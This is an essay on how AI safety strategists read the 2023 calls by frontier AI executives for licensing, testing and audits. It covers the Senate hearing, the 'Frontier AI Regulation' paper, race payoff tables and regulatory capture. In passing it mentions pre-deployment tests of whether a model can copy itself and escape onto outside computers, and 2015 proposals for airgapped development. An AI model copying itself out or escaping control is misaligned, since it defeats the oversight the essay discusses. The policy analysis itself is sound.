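# How AI safety strategists read frontier executives' 2023 calls for regulation

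## What AI executives asked governments to do in 2023

In 2023 the heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence asked governments to regulate them. In the best-known request, on 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license powerful AI models. Under a licensing rule, a company would need government permission to build or release a model above a set threshold, and the government could withdraw that permission. The rule would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies could afford to train. Microsoft endorsed Altman's request nine days later. By the end of May the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a public warning about human extinction, and in July the chief executive of Anthropic,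 one of OpenAI's main rivals, asked for compulsory safety tests.

AI safety strategists are the researchers, forecasters, funders, advocates and writers who work out how to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Because companies seldom ask for rules that would restrain them, strategists had to judge whether the AI companies were sincere in their requests and what exactly they had asked for.

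### The hearing of 16 May

Three witnesses sat before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Beside Altman were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a persistent critic of the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. Well into the session Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them to stop talking in concepts and name two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, took down the replies. Altman's had three parts:

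1. A new agency to license every project whose capabilities pass a set level, with the power to revoke a licence and to enforce safety standards.
2. A set of safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent audits, by experts who belong neither to the company nor to the agency, of whether a model meets the standards.

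Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a regime. Altman said that he loved his current job but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people.

Altman's prepared statements were softer. In his spoken opening, he said only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements. His written text, Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, used the slightly firmer "should consider", but referred to "licensing or registration requirements". Registration can be a much lighter duty than licensing, because a registered company tells the government what it is building but may not need anyone's permission. The written text also proposed no new agency. It left the standards to "multi-stakeholder processes" with input from a broad range of experts and organisations.

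Altman made the unqualified call for a licensing agency under questioning, and much of the idea came from a senator. Earlier in the session, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had asked whether AI tools should need a licence ("We've been calling for this," Altman said) and had then described an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed that revocation should clearly be one of its powers. When Kennedy questioned him later, Altman repeated Graham's idea and added tests and audits. This makes it hard to say how much of the answer was settled OpenAI policy. An unscripted reply may reflect what a witness really thinks or a wish to agree with senators. The written testimony, which contained a more limited request, is the better guide to what the company had decided to support.

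Altman also asked for limits on regulation. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where a law should set its threshold, Altman said the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate, and offhand suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He said startups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and alter, should fall under a different framework as long as their models stayed below the threshold. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the risks of an agency, Altman replied that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden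 that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He also worried that regulation might slow American industry and let China move ahead.

Altman also limited his licensing proposal to future models. When Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a scheme broad enough for such a general tool, he replied that he wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and not for what models could do that day. He was not sure how far off AGI was. By that standard GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have needed no licence. This is in some tension with the persuasion threshold he gave Ossoff, since he had already told Senator Josh Hawley that existing models' power to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. He also rejected an open letter's call that spring for a six-month pause on training systems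 more powerful than GPT-4. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length.

He also wanted international regulation, and cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. He conceded that the idea sounded naive, but argued that it was workable because training frontier models takes scarce specialised chips. The United States has power over the companies in that supply chain, he said, so it could set standards that other countries would have to adopt.

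### The alternatives in the same room

IBM instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Montgomery's written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), calls this "precision regulation". A wrench can assemble a desk or build an airplane, she wrote, but the rules for desks and airplanes do not start from the wrench. Under IBM's approach, a company using AI for credit decisions or police investigations would have to assess its effects and test it for bias, while a restaurant chatbot would face few requirements. Montgomery said that regulating AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error". When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think a new agency was needed, and on licences she said only "some of them potentially, yes".

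Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or material for election fraud, so a rule that sorts AI by use is hard to apply to a product whose uses nobody can list in advance. The objection is strongest for the systems Altman had in mind. If the danger is that a model can help make a pathogen or escape control, the harm may come before any regulated use begins.

Marcus agreed with Altman on licensing and went further. He wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, without waiting for AGI. Developers of products that reach a hundred million people would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms before a wide release. But when Welch asked about perils, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. He said lawmakers might appear to act while "nothing really happens", and that the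 requirements might be so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. Altman had named nearly the same danger a minute earlier.

Hawley thought agencies were usually captured by industry, and proposed instead letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't sue already, then said that clearer laws would be good. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade and would leave gaps, and the discussion of liability went no further that day.

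The same week, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, complained that almost nobody had worked out how a licensing scheme would operate. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, was "a little perplexed" by the proposal. The article also warned that passing a licensing law immediately could entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to build their own models.

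### What other leaders asked for

Six days after the hearing, Altman and OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even AGI, and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They expected the world to need an authority like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. They also floated an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the regime, and individual countries could follow. Below the threshold, they wanted companies and open-source projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The risks of existing systems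 seemed to them comparable to those of other internet technologies.

Microsoft supplied most of the detail that Altman had left out. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May, endorsed his call and supported a new regulator to issue and oversee the licences. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, stop at several checkpoints, have people inside and outside the company test the model before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The licensing threshold might at first be an amount of compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide over time, and later a list of capabilities. Microsoft also wanted a separate licence for the datacentres that run such models. Their operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and, in some cases, know who their customers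 were, much as banks must. In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) repeated the position and backed the licensing regime in a framework by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman.

Microsoft, however, was hardly independent of OpenAI. It had invested billions of dollars in the company and built the Iowa datacentre where OpenAI developed GPT-4. Google, which had no such tie, took a position closer to IBM's. In a white paper from the week of the hearing, which Microsoft quotes with approval, Google recommended that governments direct existing sector regulators to update their oversight to cover AI.

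On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't ask for any rule. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A forum post announcing it, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed and that Meta's had not. The organisers hoped to make extinction a respectable subject of discussion. The statement is good evidence that the executives who signed were willing to name the risk in public, but it shows almost nothing about which laws they would accept.

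On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from AI companies, effective immediately. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and counts eight commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) gives the first few as security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and investment in cybersecurity. The companies and the White House called the commitments "an important first step" in the official text, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023).

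Four days later, Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that the law could go further. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, proposed that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. This would make the kind of testing that companies had just promised the White House compulsory for all models. He also proposed that frontier companies should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards for storing their models. He based these proposals on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. They found that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. A straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models could fill in the rest within two or three years.

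Amodei proposed that a model must pass a test before anyone may sell it, a requirement much like a licence, though he did not use that word. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to oversee the testing, but NIST develops measurements and standards and does not punish companies, so the strict requirement had a weak enforcer, or at least an unspecified one. He also acknowledged that, given how hard AI systems were to control, rigorous standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". OpenAI's idea of capping the growth of capability would also slow development, but OpenAI had raised it as one option among several, for superintelligence, while Amodei was writing about the next few models.

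| Who, and when in 2023 | What they asked for or promised | How binding | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, answering Kennedy, 16 May | Licences above a capability threshold, tests before deployment, independent audits | Binding; the licence could be withdrawn | A new US agency |
| Altman, written testimony for the same hearing | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold | Binding, but the form left open | Not named |
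| IBM, 16 May | Rules for high-risk uses, with disclosure and impact assessments | Binding on those uses | Existing regulators |
| OpenAI, 22 May | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment for superintelligence projects | Voluntary at first, binding later | An international authority |
| Microsoft, 25 May | Licences for highly capable models and for the datacentres that run them | Binding | A new regulator |
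| Signatories of the extinction statement, 30 May | Priority for reducing extinction risk | Not binding | Nobody |
| Seven companies at the White House, 21 July | Testing before release, information sharing, cybersecurity | Voluntary | Nobody named |
| Amodei, 25 July | Tests that new models must pass before release | Binding | NIST to oversee; penalties not specified |

### Why the strategists cared

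Many strategists had spent years trying to get politicians to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and suddenly the companies could get politicians to listen. In *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Altman had dinner with dozens of members of Congress the night before he testified, and that several came away impressed. After the July hearing, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where strategists exchange ideas, posted extracts under the title *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe). The contributor had expected only a handful of relevant quotations and was surprised by how much of the session dealt with the subject.

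Safety advocates' next steps depended on whether the companies were allies. If Altman and Amodei wanted binding rules, an advocate could draft a bill with their help and count on their lobbyists' support, or at least their silence, when it came to a vote. An advocate who suspected that they wanted to shape the rules for their own benefit would still welcome their support, but would want people with no stake in the industry to write the threshold and the licence conditions. And if the executives' statements committed the companies to nothing, a strategy that relied on them would fail once the companies opposed a real bill. Funders faced the same choice, since independent advocacy is much more valuable if the companies will be opponents. There was little evidence to settle the question. O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, so nobody had yet had to support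 or oppose any, and no one could know that Altman would return to the Senate in 2025 to argue against requiring government approval before release.

At the May hearing, Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent in person in a way that it wasn't on television. Hawley expected any agency to end up controlled by the companies it oversaw. Blumenthal had heard many industries say they were "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then object to every rule proposed, though he sensed that these witnesses were different.

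Strategists have since read these calls in three ways. On the sincere reading, the executives wanted binding rules because they feared the risks. On the capture reading, they wanted early influence over the rules so that the rules would protect their companies. On the cheap-talk reading, they risked nothing by calling for regulation, so the calls revealed little about what the companies would accept.

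## The case that the executives wanted regulation

The simplest explanation for a company asking for regulation is that its leaders want it. Several commentators took roughly that view in May 2023. In *AI #12*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it fair to presume that any chief executive before Congress says whatever is good for the company. He still doubted that this was "the primary thing going on here", because "our fates are rather linked". A disaster on the scale Altman had warned of would harm him too. Mowshowitz also thought people should pay more attention to Altman having neither a salary nor equity in OpenAI. That removes the most obvious personal motive, but it leaves ambition, reputation and the company's need for money, and it isn't evidence about Microsoft or Anthropic.

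Mowshowitz wanted regulation himself, so he had some reason to be charitable. Eli Dourado, an economist he quoted, had less reason to be. Dourado thought Altman was wrong on the merits but doubted that he was acting selfishly. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied that personal impressions of a chief executive's sincerity shouldn't count for much when a dominant firm asks for regulation. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but he thought somebody had to answer the critics who were already arguing that Altman must be acting in bad faith, so the regulation must be good for OpenAI and therefore bad for everyone else.

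He also passed on a Twitter user's joke that cigarette and fossil fuel companies played down the risks of their products because they didn't want a regulatory moat. If telling the public that your product may kill them were a good way to keep out competitors, other industries would presumably have tried it. Senator Dick Durbin made a milder version of the point at the hearing, calling it highly unusual for a corporation to ask to be regulated. Mowshowitz named two exceptions, Facebook and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX is an awkward example for those who think the AI executives were sincere, since its leaders courted regulators while running a fraud.

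One exchange at the hearing is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this reading. Senator Blumenthal read out Altman's own earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him but talked about employment, and when pressed for his worst fear he said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Mowshowitz concluded that Altman had decided not to say that everyone might die, while hinting at it to those paying attention. Altman passed up his best chance to give extinction as the reason for a licensing law, which is surprising whether he sincerely feared extinction or was using that fear to sell the law. His evasion looks to me like caution in front of senators, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

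### What Altman wrote before OpenAI existed

The statement Blumenthal read out came from a two-part essay Altman published in early 2015. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the essay on 6 March, nine months before OpenAI launched. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups, and had no AI laboratory to protect.

Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, argued that the US government "and all other governments" should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency to do it, because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Beyond a certain point in development, the law might require:

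- work only on computers cut off from outside networks;
- human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement;
- review of parts of the code by third parties.

He was not optimistic that any of this would prevent more than accidents. He also dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country get there first, because a little regulation was unlikely to erase American companies' head start. By 2023 he was more concerned about China.

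Much of what Altman told Senator Kennedy in 2023 therefore dated from 2015: the new agency, the checks on capabilities and the outside reviewers. This makes it less likely that he was only repeating what Senator Graham had suggested earlier in the session. He had not proposed a licence in 2015. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, a newsletter article on OpenAI's proposals of May 2023, cited the same continuity to argue that "Sam Altman is sincere", though it also described him as overconfident.

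The essay also offers a little evidence about Amodei. Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked on AI risk, for reading drafts, and "especially" thanked Amodei. Amodei was evidently interested in the subject by then, but commenting on a draft doesn't show that he held a policy position.

Private correspondence from the same year is mixed evidence. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a large project to do this and added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* identifies the message as a document from Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, so Altman was not writing for the public. But he wanted the backing of Musk, a rich man who feared AI,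 and so had a reason to sound responsible.

A month later, the two men discussed a planned letter on regulation, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman suggested waiting until the lab was going, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed. He thought more people would get behind it once it was out. Waiting may have been sensible, since a lab's founder has more authority on the subject than an investor. It also means Altman was timing his public case for regulation around the needs of his own project before OpenAI had hired anyone.

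Academics with no frontier laboratory to protect shared the executives' fear of AI, so it is strained to insist that the executives must have been pretending. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

I think the 2015 material is good evidence that Altman believed the danger was real, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an actual bill. In 2015 he was asking for rules on an industry he had not yet joined, and by 2023 he had products, investors and competitors. Even in the essay, he wanted protection with "minimal drag on innovation", and a company can say of almost any bill it dislikes that the drag is more than minimal.

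### Why a company in a race might want a rule

An executive can fear a technology and still build it quickly, if slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. Such an executive might welcome a law that slowed everyone. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

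Suppose, as an illustration, that two companies share a market worth 12 units of profit. If they move at the same pace, each gets 6. If one races while the other takes time for safety, the racer gets 10 and the careful company gets 2. Each company that races also adds to the chance of a disaster, which costs both companies 2 units on average.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
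| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 instead of 6. If a law always penalizes racing by 3, racing brings 5 when the other company is careful and −1 when it races, while being careful still brings 6 or 0. Both companies then choose to be careful. Each gains 4 from the law, and should support it as long as complying costs less than that.

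Executives had been reasoning in roughly this way for years. In his email about Google, Altman started from the belief that nobody could stop AI and ended with a plan to enter the race. In their post on superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI argued that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the cost of building it falls each year and the number of builders is growing. They thought even a global surveillance regime might not be enough to stop it. If they were right, one company's restraint would achieve little, and regulation would have to reach everyone near the frontier.

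In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that made the argument explicitly. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. The text, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but their request was still not tied to a bill. The statement shows that this reasoning is common among those who build the models, but it cannot show what their employers wanted three years earlier.

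The race argument works only if the payoff table includes a risk of disaster. Without that risk, each company gets 6 when both race, the same as when both are careful. The law is then worth nothing to either of them, and even the smallest compliance cost is a reason to oppose it. So the argument assumes, rather than proves, that executives are afraid, and explains why frightened people might keep building while asking for a law.

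The same kind of dilemma can arise from a less flattering motive. Suppose nobody fears a disaster, but racing costs each racer 2 units in chips and salaries. If both race, they get 4 each, and if both are careful, they get 6 each. They would again like the government to hold them both back, this time for the same reason that members of a cartel like a production quota. So we can't tell from support for a common rule alone whether the companies are worried about the public or about their expenses.

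Whether an executive wants a law also depends on its terms. If A is ahead in the original example and would take 9 of the 12 units when both race, the risk reduces that to 5. A law that lets B catch up gives A 6, a gain of only 1, while a law that preserves A's lead gives it 9. If the law binds A but leaves a foreign rival free to race, A gets nothing, as in the top right-hand cell. A frightened American executive could therefore sincerely want an international regime but have doubts about a national one, which fits Altman's interest in something like the IAEA.

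These qualifications make the argument more realistic, but they also make it easy to excuse any refusal to support a bill. The argument still predicts that a company that wants a rule binding everyone will support a concrete bill that covers its main rivals and whose safety benefits outweigh its burdens. OpenAI's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models, therefore counts against the argument unless the company could show that the bill failed one of those conditions. If a company says it would accept a rule but not this one, that claim can be checked against the text of the bill.

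### What the companies' researchers proposed

Some people at the companies had been working out the details of regulation, which one might not expect if the calls had been only a gesture. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how a government could regulate frontier models. Four of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes. Markus Anderljung led policy work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he described advising both governments and developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind on what they should do. OpenAI's post on superintelligence acknowledges Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, two of the paper's OpenAI authors, so they were fairly close to the people writing the company's public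 positions.

The paper covers general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It identifies three obstacles to regulating them: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. As an example of quick spread, it cites Meta's LLaMA, which the company shared only with approved researchers but which users posted on public websites within a week. The paper argues that rules on how people use AI would come too late for some of these dangers, so regulation should begin while a model is still in development.

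They proposed that governments build up three things:

1. **Safety standards**, which experts, companies, academics and consumer groups would develop together, and which could later become law. At a minimum, developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how well they could control it, let outside experts examine it, decide on deployment according to the risk found, and keep checking after release, perhaps every three months.
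2. **Visibility**, meaning that regulators know what is being built. Governments could require reports, audit developers and protect whistleblowers.
3. **Enforcement**, from voluntary certification, which the authors thought insufficient, through fines and exclusion from the market, to licences.

The paper says that developers should not release a model if they cannot reduce its severe risks with enough confidence, and that they should consider deleting it. The paper also suggests that standards might forbid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, measured partly by the compute used in training.

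The paper was more careful about licensing than Altman had been in front of Kennedy. A licence to deploy would work somewhat like approval of a medicine. The developer would have to meet the safety standards before wide release and keep meeting them afterwards. The paper said a licence to develop might be needed as well, because someone could steal a model before release and because companies use models internally long before the public sees them. It cited as a precedent the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights. But it considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the paper, said the right regime "may even include licensing requirements".

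They also discussed regulatory capture, the danger that worried Altman's critics. Regulators are easier to capture when they know less than the companies they regulate, and most frontier expertise is inside those companies. Even with enough expertise, they wrote, regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and its designers should actively combat this. They suggested involving many interest groups in rulemaking, relying on independent experts, making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, and subsidising compliance for smaller developers. They conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held the licences. It would be odd for people who wanted regulation to protect incumbents to recommend ways of preventing that, though a legislature could easily leave those recommendations out.

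Some strategists thought the paper too weak. In a post named after it, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss catastrophic AI risk, complained that the paper suggested licensing only half-heartedly and did not call for government oversight of training runs. The critic thought fines and public shaming were hopeless against a technology that might kill everyone. Justin Bullock, a co-author of the paper, replied that the aim had been to find what a diverse group could agree on. Anderljung himself thought the world would need "the more intense versions" of the proposals, with licences or prior approval for deployment and ideally for risky training runs. He thought cloud providers might have to check that customers buying large amounts of compute held a licence.

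Anderljung added that loud calls for burdensome regulation can backfire when they come from industry, because people may assume ulterior motives. If he is right, someone at OpenAI who wanted strict rules had a reason to keep quiet and leave the advocacy to academics. This is plausible, but it is dangerous for a strategist to rely on, because it means interpreting a company's silence as a sign of support.

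The paper shows that serious people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thought about how to regulate their employers, but it does not commit those employers to anything. Anderljung and colleagues stated that authorship did not imply endorsement by any author's organisation, or even the author's agreement with every claim. The LessWrong critic took OpenAI's listing of the paper on its research page as a partial endorsement, but companies list a lot of research on such pages that their lobbyists never mention. Even if a governance researcher spends a year designing a licensing scheme, a different department decides what the company tells legislators.

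### When the leader is sincere and the company is not

Altman may therefore have sincerely wanted regulation while OpenAI, as an organisation, did not. Lawyers worried about liability, product managers with launch dates, investors and lobbyists all help shape a company's position on a bill, along with its chief executive. Each may have a reasonable objection to one clause, so a company can end up opposing a bill even if nobody there thinks the danger is imaginary.

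The explanation that the chief executive wanted regulation more than his organisation did fits OpenAI better than its rivals. Altman made his clearest request for licensing when answering senators' questions, while his written testimony was more cautious, as one would expect if this explanation were right. Microsoft, by contrast, published its support for licensing as company policy. If it later opposed a similar rule, one executive's enthusiasm could not explain the inconsistency.

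The absence of a chief executive's signature can also give the wrong impression of a company's position, as it did with OpenAI and "Pacing the Frontier". Altman did not sign the petition, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, though he said in an interview that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, and Notebookcheck records that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement as companies after it appeared.

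I find the split between leader and company a plausible explanation for one decision, but less plausible for many. A chief executive cannot read every letter his policy staff send, but he can find out what his company has said about a prominent bill on the risk he calls existential, and he can usually change it. If he knows the company's position and lets it stand, it is also his, whatever he privately fears. He may still fully believe his warnings but care more about winning the race or keeping his investors than about getting the law passed.

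An executive's fear gave an advocate in 2023 reason to ask for a meeting and bring a draft bill. Before counting the company's lobbyists as supporters, the advocate still needed the company's position on the bill's text, preferably in writing and before the vote.

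## The case that licensing would have protected the leading companies

Many people who heard Altman ask for a licensing agency concluded that he wanted protection from competitors. The day after the hearing, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that a licence was "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". Investors would put less money into an AI startup if it might have to wait for permission to sell its product, especially if the leading companies had influenced the criteria. A startup that built something good anyway could apply for a licence or sell itself to a company that already had one. Applying would be slow and risky, so Gans expected selling to look attractive, at a price that favoured the buyer. He thought regulation by the Food and Drug Administration had already produced this relationship between biotechnology startups and large drug companies. Antitrust law would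 not help, because the government would have created the barrier.

Gans was applying an idea from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the rules mainly serve the industry's interests. If he was right, it is not strange for a company to ask for regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites Stigler in arguing against special laws for new technologies. The usual explanation for the pattern Stigler described, which Dickinson takes from another economist, Mancur Olson, is that a favourable rule is worth a lot to each company in an industry, so each will pay lobbyists to get it. The same rule costs each member of the public very little, so hardly anyone organises against it.

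A licensing law could help a leading company in two ways. It could impose a cost that the company can afford and its smaller rivals can't, and it could let the company influence the licensing agency's requirements. Critics often don't distinguish between the two, although a legislature would need different safeguards against each.

### A cost that only large companies can afford

Some costs of a licence hardly depend on how many customers a company has. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The same is roughly true of audits and legal work on the application. Suppose these costs come to $5 million a year for any company that needs a licence. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

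| | Large company | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,000 | 10 |
| Costs before any licence | 1,800 | 8 |
| Profit with no licensing law | 200 | 2 |
| Profit if every developer needs a licence | 195 | −3 |
| Profit if only models that cost over $100 million to train need one | 195 | 2 |

If every developer needs a licence, the large company spends 0.25% of its revenue on compliance and the startup spends half of its revenue, so the startup closes or finds a buyer. Compliance costs the large company money too, and it comes out ahead only if enough of its rivals' customers move to it. Suppose twenty such startups close, with $200 million of revenue between them, and the large company picks up half of that revenue and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. It gains $20 million, and after paying $5 million for compliance, its profit rises from $200 million to $215 million. It needs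 only an eighth of the startups' revenue to cover the cost of compliance.

The cost does the damage because it is fixed. If the government instead charged every company 0.25% of revenue, the startup would owe $25,000. Subsidies for smaller developers, which Anderljung and colleagues had recommended, would have much the same effect.

A threshold changes the result. In the last row of the table, the startup trains a model for, say, $3 million and needs no licence, while the large company pays its $5 million and gains no customers. Commercially, the large company should oppose this law. Altman had asked for something much closer to the last row than to the one above it, since he told the senators that startups and open-source projects below the threshold should fall under a different framework. Critics who pictured a ten-person company overwhelmed by paperwork were describing a law he hadn't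 requested.

A threshold would still leave companies trying to reach the frontier subject to licensing. For a challenger spending $150 million to train a model, the licence would add only about 3% to the bill. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an interview with an economist at an American think tank, who said that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argued the opposite on Econlib, an economics website, writing that the capital needed makes entry difficult and regulatory capture "makes it virtually impossible". On compliance costs alone, the think-tank economist's argument is stronger.

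Delay is a more serious barrier than paperwork. If the challenger's investors expect a return of 20% a year and the agency takes six months to decide, waiting costs them $15 million, three times as much as complying. The leading companies would also have to wait for permission for new models, but they could sell older ones in the meantime. By Altman's account, GPT-4 would have needed no licence, so OpenAI could have sold a good product while everyone waited. The agency might also refuse the challenger a licence, which would worry investors from the start.

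A threshold set at today's frontier will also cover many more models later, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the law sets the threshold at a fixed amount of computation, and the price of computation halves every two years. A training run at the threshold that costs $100 million when the law passes will cost $12.5 million six years later.

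A capability threshold could cover small companies much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the cost of reaching a listed capability falls to a quarter each year, a model that costs $100 million now will cost $6.25 million in two years. The startup in the table might then raise enough money to train a model that needs a licence, but not enough to pay for the licence. Altman told the senators that he preferred a capability threshold because it was more accurate, and on safety grounds he had a good argument, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whoever trained it. But the more closely a law's threshold matches the danger, the more small companies it will eventually cover, so a legislature that wants to protect both the public and competition will have to pay for some of those companies' compliance.

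### Why open-source developers objected

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most visible person to accuse the other laboratories of seeking regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, took a similar view, as did many defenders of open-source AI. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so a fixed cost of $5 million can't explain its opposition.

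Licence conditions could have favoured companies that kept their models private. Microsoft wanted licensed developers to keep monitoring their models after release, and Altman wanted the agency to be able to withdraw a licence. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use and switch it off, but one that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't recall them and, Ball notes, often can't monitor their use. For models above the licensing threshold, such conditions would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already kept the weights of their best models private, so they would have had to change much less.

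This is a serious argument that the proposals favoured some large companies over others. It doesn't show that anyone designed them to do so, because someone who believed that some models are too dangerous to release without a way to recall them would propose the same conditions. It also leaves open whether a rule that benefits its sponsors can still be a good one.

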